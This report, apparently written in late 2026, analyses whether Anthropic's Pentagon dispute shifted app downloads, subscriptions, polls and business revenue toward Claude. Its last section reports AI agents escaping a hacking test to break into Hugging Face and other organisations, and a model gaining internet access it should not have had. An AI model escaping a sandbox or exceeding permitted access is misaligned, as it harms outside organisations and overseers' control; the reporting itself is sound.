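Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. It blocked both the supply chain label and Trump's order to federal agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Chambers (2026) adds that it also covered Hegseth's attempt to shut Anthropic out of defence supply work, and that Lin thought Anthropic was likely to win. She suspended the injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal. The rush to download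 Claude came almost four weeks before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause it.

### What the app data recorded

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published Sensor Tower's estimates. The table shows changes from the previous day in the United States, with a dash where Lee gives no figure:

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
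|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude: daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT: downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT: daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT: uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT: one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |

Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, a rise of 295%. Lee compares this with a usual figure of 9%, which is the average daily change in uninstalls over the previous 30 days, not the share of users who delete the app each day. Uninstalls can't really have been growing by 9% a day, or they would have multiplied 13-fold in a month. A count that fluctuates will have a positive average percentage change even if it isn't growing. If it goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100, it rises by 50% and then falls by 33%, an average of about +8%. The 9% therefore mainly reflects ordinary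 fluctuation, though a rise of 295% is far larger than the usual daily changes.

Uninstalls stayed high for at least a few days. From Saturday to Tuesday they averaged 200% above the previous month's level, according to Lee. At that rate, there were as many uninstalls in those four days as in 12 ordinary days.

Claude's two increases compound to 107%, so its downloads roughly doubled between Thursday and Saturday. Appfigures estimated that they rose 88% on Saturday alone and that Claude passed ChatGPT in American downloads that day, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Sensor Tower dates that to Monday. A third firm, Similarweb, estimated that ChatGPT was still well ahead on Sunday, with about 312,000 downloads to Claude's 186,000, according to Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads*. Similarweb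 estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by about 4% that day, while Sensor Tower estimated that they fell by 5%. All three firms agree that Claude's downloads rose steeply, but their figures for any single day are clearly rough.

Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first place on Saturday, and was still first four days later. How much of this rise can be attributed to the dispute depends on Claude's rank just before it. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude had stayed in the top ten since the Super Bowl commercials, but according to Sensor Tower it was outside the top 20 on 22 February.

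The percentage increases in one-star reviews were large because they started from a small base. Lee says that ChatGPT received over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, up 480% from Sunday. The daily changes imply about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, so the widely reported 775% increase on Saturday was roughly 380 additional reviews. Even 5,000 is tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT, and people who leave one-star reviews may keep using the app.

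ChatGPT's fall in daily users is also less dramatic than it looks. Many people use it for work or school, so some decline on a Saturday is normal, though Lee doesn't say how much. She reports that on Sunday the app's daily users were down only 2% from the previous week, and visits to the website were down 17%. But her comparison date, 23 February, was a Monday. Comparing a Sunday with a Monday probably exaggerates both losses, especially for the website, which people are more likely to use at a desk.

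On Monday 2 March the number of people using ChatGPT worldwide rose by 3%, and the number using Claude rose by 10%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so it added about 18 times as many daily users that day.

### How many people left

No firm seems to have published the number of uninstalls, but Similarweb's download figures give a rough idea of the scale. If Americans normally delete the ChatGPT app about as often as they download it, around 300,000 times a day, eight extra days' worth of deletions in four days would be 2.4 million. This estimate may be far off, since nobody outside the analytics firms knows the usual number. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or close an account, and some people will have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser or reinstalled the app later.

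Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimates the effect of 10 million people leaving ChatGPT, a deliberately high number. ChatGPT would lose about 1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users. If 5% of those who left were paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and $10 million a month. Alberto calculates this as 0.33% of the company's target of about $30 billion for 2026, which would be right for ten months of losses, though he doesn't say he means that. Over twelve months, the loss would be $120 million, or 0.4% of the target, which is still small.

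The 5% assumption matters more than the arithmetic. About 5% of all users pay, but a campaign that tells people to cancel their subscriptions should attract a higher share of paying customers. QuitGPT, the main boycott campaign, claimed 2.5 million participants in early March. If every one of them had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, which over a year is 2% of its annual target. That is five times the loss in Alberto's example, from a quarter as many people. OpenAI could still bear it, though investors would probably notice.

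Alberto also uses a threshold from an experiment in which a minority overturned a group's convention once it reached 25% of the group. For ChatGPT, that would be 225 million people. He admits that the experiment concerned social norms in small groups. A convention works only if people agree on it, but one person can change chatbots alone. A boycott therefore doesn't need a particular share of users to have an effect, and each departure costs OpenAI about the same.

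QuitGPT's totals don't show how many people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop using the app and people who had shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who shares a post may never have used ChatGPT, and someone who signs the website and shares two posts might be counted three times. By June the claim had reached four million, which the organizers based on signatures, share counts and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. An earlier, much narrower figure comes from TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, which reports that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges saying that they had cancelled their subscriptions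 or would do so. TechRadar found that number difficult to verify.

Anthropic's gain is also uncertain. Digiday suggests that the $200 million contract may turn out to be the best marketing money anyone in Silicon Valley has spent for years. Lee reports that revenue from subscriptions bought in Claude's app rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, or 60% in total. If the app had been earning about $500,000 a day, close to Appfigures' estimate for its best day earlier in February, and the whole increase had lasted a year, Anthropic would have gained about $110 million. That is less than the contract's maximum value, though it leaves out subscriptions bought on the website and any business customers who came because of the dispute. It is also far less than the billions in revenue that Anthropic argued it could lose through the government's ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic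 Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A company considering a similar refusal could not count on new app revenue to cover its losses.

### Safety, politics and the military

No published survey seems to have asked people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend why they did it, but the timing gives a little evidence. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on Friday, before OpenAI announced its deal that night, so the first increase was probably a response to Anthropic's refusal or to its sudden fame. ChatGPT's uninstalls jumped on Saturday, when the deal was the main news.

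People were already leaving ChatGPT over politics before the dispute began. QuitGPT started in January, after records showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The organizers call the donation "the spark" in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) lists other complaints from early February, including the immigration agency ICE's use of OpenAI's technology, and reports a claim of 700,000 participants. By the campaign's own loose definition, more than a quarter of the 2.5 million had joined before the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people were still giving the donation as a reason for leaving that weekend.

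Opinion polls show that the dispute became partisan. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Anthropic's refusal, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But 58% of Democrats, compared with 43% of Republicans, said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how people use their technology, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

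Two weeks later, Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters whether they sided with Anthropic or Hegseth (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% with Hegseth and 21% weren't sure. Democrats favored Anthropic 78% to 4%, while Republicans favored Hegseth 62% to 14%. Change Research nevertheless describes support for Anthropic as holding "across party lines".

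Many Republicans evidently supported the principle but not the company defending it. The polls differ in their samples and wording, but Trump had also attacked Anthropic between the polls, and Change Research named his defence secretary in its question. Republican support for Anthropic might have been much higher if a Democratic administration had made the same demand. Not every poll found Anthropic ahead. The market-research company EMI Research Solutions (2026) found overall support evenly divided.

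Dislike of military work could also have made people prefer Claude, even though Anthropic had sold its models to the military and wanted to keep doing so. In Change Research's poll, 44% of voters from military families sided with Anthropic and 35% with Hegseth, so support for the company wasn't confined to people hostile to the armed forces. But opposition to AI in war was common. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described the dispute to respondents in May and then asked what they thought about "AI being used in war". The firm reports that opposition dominated the answers and that respondents from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. The question's wording allowed respondents to praise Anthropic for opposing the use of AI in war, which it had not done.

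One comment that Slingshot published suggests another motive. A 62-year-old Democrat in Ohio said she felt more positive about Anthropic because she didn't want an AI maker "that will bow down to anybody". She admired the company's independence and might have felt the same if the dispute had been about something else.

Safety in the ordinary sense probably mattered too. In ITIF's survey, 75% thought AI was not reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, which was Amodei's argument about weapons. The surveillance limit may have been even more popular. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53% said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% said the same about analysing Americans' personal data, including 52% of Republicans.

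The surveillance limit protected only people in America, and in his statement Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Yet Claude also became the top free iPhone app in six other countries, including Canada and Germany. Customers there may have admired the stand, disliked Trump, or been curious about an app that was suddenly in the news.

Not everyone thought the dispute showed that Anthropic was careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She blamed Anthropic for half the problem because she thought it had exaggerated its models' abilities for years and so encouraged the government to rely on them. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause training that same week.

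Publicity must explain part of the increase, though nobody can say how much. Just before the refusal, 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot. A few days later, the president's attack had made it national news. Still, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that only 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic in mid-March, compared with 74% for OpenAI, so some people who downloaded Claude may have only just learned that it existed. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic.

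On 2 March, in the middle of the surge, Anthropic made switching to Claude easier by offering its memory feature for free and simplifying the transfer of saved memories from other chatbots, according to DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout* (2026). This came too late to have caused the weekend's downloads, but it may have helped keep some of the new users.

### Brand scores before and after

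The quickest measure of the companies' reputations came from Pulsar, a firm that analyses online conversation. It scored the tone of discussion about each company out of 100 between 20 February and 4 March. Digiday reports the results:

| | Before OpenAI's deal | After OpenAI's deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.2 | 63.9 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI | 55.5 | 49.3 | −6.2 |
| Anthropic's lead | 5.7 | 14.6 | +8.9 |

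Digiday gives the first gap as 4 points, but the scores differ by 5.7. About 70% of the increase in Anthropic's lead came from the fall in OpenAI's score, and the rest came from a rise in Anthropic's. Pulsar's scores, like the #Keep4o posts, reflect only the people who chose to post. The "after" period also includes the days following OpenAI's amendment, so the scores can't show whether the new contract language won anyone back.

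The May reputation survey by Axios and Harris is more representative, but it came too late to isolate the dispute's effect. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. The Pentagon contract and Brockman's donation may each have widened that gap. A company whose supporters come mostly from one party can lose customers for reasons unrelated to how safely it develops AI.

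## Subscriptions and brand ratings after March 2026

The number of Americans paying for Claude was still growing in mid-May 2026, either because people who rushed to it at the end of February stayed and paid or because others joined. This growth began before the Pentagon dispute, so only part of it can be a reward for Anthropic's refusal. Brand ratings changed much less, and Google gained more goodwill than Anthropic.

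### Counting the people who pay

Indagari, a firm that analyses card transactions, tracks the spending of about 28 million American consumers. The number of them paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), and Claude's revenue from them rose about as much. Sign-ups spiked in March, and the gains continued afterwards. Indagari can estimate trends from its sample but not totals, so the 75% rise doesn't show how many paying customers Claude has.

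Anthropic said that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes the doubling to Indagari, probably by mistake, because Indagari's later figure is lower. Anthropic's claim seems to date from about March. If so, its subscriptions doubled in roughly three months by its own count, while the number of paying customers in Indagari's panel took more than four months to grow by 75%.

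Both figures can be right. Indagari also counts people who buy API tokens, the units programmers pay for when they run Claude in their own software. In an invented example, a panel has 70 Claude subscribers and 30 people who buy only tokens in January. If the subscribers double to 140 and the token buyers increase to 35, the total rises by only 75%, from 100 to 175. Anthropic also presumably counts subscribers worldwide, while Indagari counts only Americans. Indagari's panel misses subscriptions that employers pay for, and it may miss those bought through Apple's store, which can look like payments to Apple on a card statement.

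EMARKETER reports that the steepest rise in new subscribers came between late January and the end of February, and notes that this period included the dispute. However, the dispute overlapped with only the last few days, since Hegseth's ultimatum came on 24 February. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early February, match the timing of the rise better. Record numbers of lapsed customers also returned in February. They already knew Claude, so a new model or feature is a likely reason, though the commercials may simply have reminded them of Claude.

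In June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Indagari's data end in mid-May, so they can't support The Next Web's suggestion that this clash helped Claude with consumers, as the earlier one had.

No published figure covers only the people who first tried Claude in the week of the dispute, though they would be the best test of whether such a story wins lasting customers. The Next Web reports that Sensor Tower found ChatGPT kept more of its new sign-ups than Claude did, although the gap was closing. This is compatible with Indagari's result, since a company can lose most of its new users and still gain paying customers, because people who pay are a small and unusually committed part of those who try an app.

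Claude also started from a small base. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* reports that ChatGPT had 50 million paying subscribers in February, or 5.6% of its weekly users. Anthropic had not published a subscriber count for Claude by late June, and outside estimates of Claude's consumer audience ranged from 18 million to 30 million. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites an Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Emarketer's Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

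### Subscribers who paid for both

YipitData collects emailed receipts from an American panel, so it can follow the same subscribers for months. Its *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* counts how many people who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 were still paying for it on 30 June 2026. Of the 40,857 who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, 80.4% kept ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who paid for both. The 7.9-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is under 2 points.

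YipitData also reports how many of the dual subscribers ended up with only one of the two services. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| Dual subscribers after six months | Share | People (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Still paid for both | 67.5% | 1,650 |
| Paid only for Claude | 24.7% | 600 |
| Paid only for ChatGPT | 5.0% | 120 |
| Paid for neither | 2.8% | 70 |

People who stopped paying for one service were almost five times as likely to drop ChatGPT as Claude, and about 92% were still paying for Claude. This is the clearest sign in the payment data that customers who knew both products well preferred Claude.

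It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic on a large scale. If the dual subscribers had kept ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, about 190 more of them would still have been paying for it in June, which is less than half a percent of the 43,296 ChatGPT subscribers in the study. About 8,000 of the people who left ChatGPT were not paying for Claude in December. Some of them may have moved to Claude later, perhaps because of the dispute, but YipitData left people who first added Claude in 2026 for further research.

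Everyone in the smaller group was already paying for Claude in December, before the Super Bowl commercials and the dispute with the Pentagon. This also makes safety an unlikely reason for their original choice of Claude, or at least rules out the two events that did most to publicise it. The dispute may have helped some of them decide which subscription to keep, but YipitData publishes only the figures for the start and end of the period, so its data don't show whether cancellations bunched around 28 February.

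People who pay for two chatbots have an extra reason to cancel one, since the two largely do the same job. Dual subscribers would probably have been quicker to leave ChatGPT even if none of them had thought worse of OpenAI. A comparison with people who paid for both ChatGPT and Gemini would show how much of the 7.9 points comes from paying for two chatbots. It wouldn't explain why so many more people kept Claude than ChatGPT, but an obvious possible explanation is that people who already have the most popular chatbot usually pay for a second because they want it for something in particular.

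The counting method could have affected the result too. YipitData treated subscriptions bought directly from a company as active for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation. It says it may have missed some ChatGPT cancellations, which would make ChatGPT's retention look too high, and the same rule could have inflated Claude's. The panel is also slightly more male and better off than the country as a whole. YipitData says its finding is an association and doesn't show that Claude caused people to leave.

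### What the brand trackers recorded

Two trackers cover the months around the dispute. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reports which AI tool recent users of generative AI most prefer. From February to July 2026, 33.7% chose ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini and 6.1% Claude. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, uses the daily surveys of the polling firm Morning Consult to compare net trust in April 2026 with a year earlier. The table gives the changes from both in percentage points:

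| Product and company | Preference, February to July 2026 | Net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.8 | +6.0 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | −5.9 | −2.2 |
| Grok (xAI) | – | −5.5 |

Morning Consult asked about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI by company name and about Gemini and Copilot by product name.

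ChatGPT's loss of preference is consistent with a lasting boycott, although the app was already losing share before the boycott. But Claude gained very little, while Gemini gained more than eight times as much, and Anthropic's stand wasn't what drew people to Gemini. Some ChatGPT users could still have switched to Claude while a similar number of Claude users moved to Gemini. YouGov's comparison starts in February, when the commercials may already have raised Claude's score, so it could understate Claude's gain. The dispute began in the last days of February, so its effect should still appear in the figures.

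Anthropic's 1.4-point gain in trust could easily be due to chance. Morning Consult surveys 700 to 5,000 people per brand each month, and even with 5,000 in each April, the margin of error for the change would be about 2 points. Gemini's rise and xAI's fall are less likely to be due to chance. xAI's fall is consistent with the scandal over Grok's images, but Perplexity fell by almost as much (5.4 points) without a comparable scandal.

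In surveys from March and April, when the dispute was fresh, 73% of American adults had no opinion of Anthropic or didn't know whether they trusted it, compared with 44% for OpenAI. Net trust in the two companies was almost identical, at +8 for Anthropic (17% trusted it and 9% distrusted it) and +9 for OpenAI (32% and 23%). Among people with an opinion, 65% trusted Anthropic, modestly more than the 58% who trusted OpenAI but less than the 72% who trusted Gemini.

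Trust in ChatGPT also changed in ways that the Pentagon contract doesn't explain well, since a contract with the American military should have mattered most to Americans. Trust fell by 1.4 points in the United States over the year, less than in Canada (3.1) or Australia (6.5), and rose by 4.6 points in Britain.

Claude's most striking increase was among Gen Z, people born since the late 1990s. Search Engine Journal's *Gen Z Now Treats Claude And OpenAI Like Consumer Brands* reports YouGov's finding that consideration of Claude among American Gen Z adults rose from 14.2% to 28.1% between the first and second quarters of 2026. OpenAI's rose from 10.1% to 22.1%, even though people were boycotting the company in March, and ChatGPT, which YouGov tracks separately, also gained. These similar increases suggest that young people were not punishing one company and rewarding the other.

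These scores also call for caution because YouGov picked the ten fastest risers from more than 2,000 brands, which favours brands whose first reading was low by chance. Google Assistant was also on the list, rising from 8.1% to 15.8% while Google was steering people away from it and towards Gemini. Laughlin found that Gen Z had the lowest net trust in AI brands of any group he reports (+4.1, against +17.7 for millennials). Many young people evidently consider buying from AI companies they don't especially trust.

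People who use Claude think much better of it than people who have only heard of it. Among Americans aware of each brand, YouGov gave Claude a score of 15.2 for general impression and ChatGPT 22.4, and Claude was also behind on quality. Claude led on customer satisfaction, with 62.5 to Gemini's 56.0 and ChatGPT's 55.0. Claude's best scores therefore came from people who had tried it, whereas a reputation for safety ought to show up among non-users, who have only the company's reputation to go on. The higher scores among users agree with Zou's earlier finding that trust in smaller AI companies comes mainly through use.

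Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, a separate study from May 2026, supports the same conclusion. Claude scored 47.4 for reputation, slightly below the average for eleven AI brands and well below Gemini (61.2) and ChatGPT (58.3). Only 23.9% said that Claude aligned with their values, even though its maker had made national news over its values about two months before. Awareness of Claude had risen by 13 points in four months, and use among people earning over $100,000 had nearly doubled to 17.1%.

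The study's reputation scores come from only 302 adults, so its percentages have a margin of error of about 5 points, and those for high earners alone would be much less certain. It also estimates that 13.3% of adults actively use Claude, more than twice Emarketer's forecast for internet users. Morning Consult emphasises that safety guardrails ranked first among things that would increase people's trust in AI, with 44%. But more control for users got 41%, better accuracy 40% and clearer privacy protection 39%, and these results are too close to rank reliably with a sample of 302. Respondents who chose guardrails also didn't necessarily want companies to delay a model.

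### Other reasons to choose Claude

Usefulness for programming is the best-supported alternative explanation. EMARKETER lists Claude Code, a programming tool, among the features that persuaded people to upgrade, along with Claude Cowork, which does office tasks, and Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer. Willison argues that products of this kind finally gave Anthropic and OpenAI something people would pay well for. In YouGov's survey, 7.1% of knowledge workers preferred Claude, compared with 1.9% of frontline and operational workers. This gap is easier to explain by Claude's usefulness for office work than by a reputation for safety, which has no obvious reason to appeal more to knowledge workers.

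Programmers and other enthusiasts were warming to Claude long before 2026. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, through December 2025, and used a language model to classify the tone of those that mentioned a single AI product. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share of posts about Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35% and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46%. The paper links Anthropic's best results to Claude Code and the fit between model and product. People who join a forum about chatbots aren't typical customers, and the classifier made some mistakes, but the dispute can't have caused this improvement, which came before it.

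New models have doubled Claude's audience before. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses Sensor Tower's worldwide data on seven chatbot apps from May 2023 to December 2025. It reports that Claude's daily users rose by 102% around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and that revenue grew in proportion. That increase was larger than the 75% in Indagari's data, and it happened without a dispute with the government. By December 2025 Claude had about 2.5 million daily app users, under 1% of the total, but its revenue per user was more than three times ChatGPT's. Claude's high share of paying customers therefore also predates the dispute.

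Cohen and colleagues also found that the whole market grew around each of the 15 product launches they studied. When one company released a model, its rivals usually gained users too. They acknowledge that launches often overlapped and that publicity or ordinary growth could account for the pattern. Still, the pattern helps explain why Claude could gain so many customers without much visible loss to ChatGPT, which passed one billion monthly users in May. It also helps explain why two-thirds of YipitData's dual subscribers kept paying for both.

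Advertising may have helped, since Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign ran in the weeks when new subscriptions were rising fastest. Search Engine Journal partly credits the campaign for Claude's rise among Gen Z, along with new products and looser usage limits. It gives similar credit to OpenAI's Super Bowl campaign for Codex, its programming tool. But the new model released in the same week could explain the growth instead.

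Price is the weakest of these explanations for consumers. Most of the new subscribers took the $20 plan, and Cohen and colleagues describe Anthropic's prices as comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI had also introduced an $8 plan, so anyone who mainly wanted to save money had a reason to choose ChatGPT. However, Claude's looser usage limits gave subscribers more for the same $20, and many of the people in YipitData's panel who cancelled probably did so to stop paying for two subscriptions.

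Anthropic's stand may still have contributed. Cohen and colleagues think that refusing some uses may strengthen Anthropic's brand with professionals, but they are uncertain whether this will attract or repel customers. People can also have several reasons for subscribing. Someone who had been hearing for months that Claude was good for programming may have finally subscribed the week Anthropic was in the news.

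### Business customers

Businesses contribute more to Anthropic's income than individual subscribers do. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that sales reached $11.6 billion from April to June 2026, and that much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case responsible AI.

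Anthropic's sales for the first half of the year were $16.29 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $4.7 billion. Revenue grew by almost 150% in the quarter after the Pentagon dispute. People who argue that principled stands help sales could cite this growth as strong support.

But much of the increase probably came from organisations that had already chosen Claude. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900, even after allowing for those who had cut back or left. Quarterly sales rose nearly 15-fold in the year to June, so these older customers would account for roughly 60% of current revenue, though the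 two figures cover slightly different dates. A good reputation can help a company win customers, but it is a poor explanation for a ninefold increase in their spending.

The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Many of them may be earlier customers whose spending has since passed that threshold. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a single large company's decision can affect sales more than a widespread consumer boycott.

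Some of the growth in the second quarter may also have come from customers paying more for similar work. Willison reports that in April both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models with higher API prices, and that both had ways to charge business customers those prices instead of giving them the steep discounts they used to get.

AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* reports that in May Anthropic overtook OpenAI in share of business spending for the first time on the Ramp AI Index. The site gives no percentages, so this is weak evidence, though it fits the growth in the prospectus. Ramp provides corporate cards and expense software, and its customers may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. A supplier that charges more for each task can also lead on spending even if fewer companies use it.

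When businesses talk publicly about Claude, they often talk about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they were spending on Claude. These are reasons to spend less on a supplier, but they are weak evidence of why a company chose it.

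Business customers also seem to react quickly to model quality. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, though growth had slowed sharply. He thinks it slowed mainly because Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practice. People disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and there were problems over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model. He also mentions claims that use is seasonally low in the summer. He expected growth to recover because of a better model, Opus 5.5, not because of anything to do with safety. This is one well-informed observer's opinion, not a survey of buyers.

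EMARKETER argues instead that a supplier's record on safety, ethics and transparency is becoming a factor in what businesses buy, but its evidence is the growth in $20 consumer subscriptions. A company choosing an AI supplier usually has to satisfy lawyers, security staff and a budget, and by safety they mostly mean protecting the company's own data and avoiding costly errors. They may give a supplier credit for refusing to help with mass surveillance, but they may also see a dispute with the government as a risk. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could lead to political backlash, and defence contractors had an obvious reason to avoid a supplier that the Pentagon was trying to exclude.

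Surveys of corporate buyers could settle some of this, but venture-capital firms that own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI run some of these surveys. The firms gain when a company they own shares in seems to be winning, and they can easily recruit respondents from businesses they have funded, whose managers may share their enthusiasm. Their surveys can still be accurate, and a result that embarrasses the sponsor deserves extra weight, as does the early investor's remark to Axios about the cost of Claude. A more useful survey would ask companies that had recently changed supplier why they did so, before showing them any list of reasons that included safety.

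## Agent break-ins and pauses in training, July to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training twice, and the heads of both companies called for slower development. In September most Americans still thought that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm. Yet ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users between the end of July and the end of September, so any users it lost because of the break-ins were outnumbered by new ones.

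### What the public heard

The best-known break-in began on 11 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Some of the agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

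On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure was awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful than its competitors.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had halted some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. That month a researcher publicly quit Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of that within the next decade at more than 10%.

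A second pause started on 20 September, after a research model gained internet access it should not have had. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

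During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

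In mid-October, a casual news reader could have thought that OpenAI's best models were still on hold, and might have been unsure why. OpenAI blamed the September incident, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Customers who wanted to reward OpenAI for its caution, or leave because of its carelessness, had confusing information to go on.

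### Three polls in September

Pollsters surveyed Americans three times in the second half of September. YouGov ran the first poll, which CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports. Reuters and Ipsos ran the second. The third came from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents that poll's results.

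| Poll | Dates in September | Adults | Margin of error | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | 2.5 points | Slow AI down, but don't stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | 3 points | 73% worry that companies do too little to prevent serious harm |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | 2.9 points | 64% say AI is developing too quickly |

The first two polls ended before news of the second pause, and the third overlapped with it, so they mostly measured reactions to the break-ins, the August pause and Amodei's essay. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the calls for a slowdown, but one pause and some public appeals evidently did not satisfy them.

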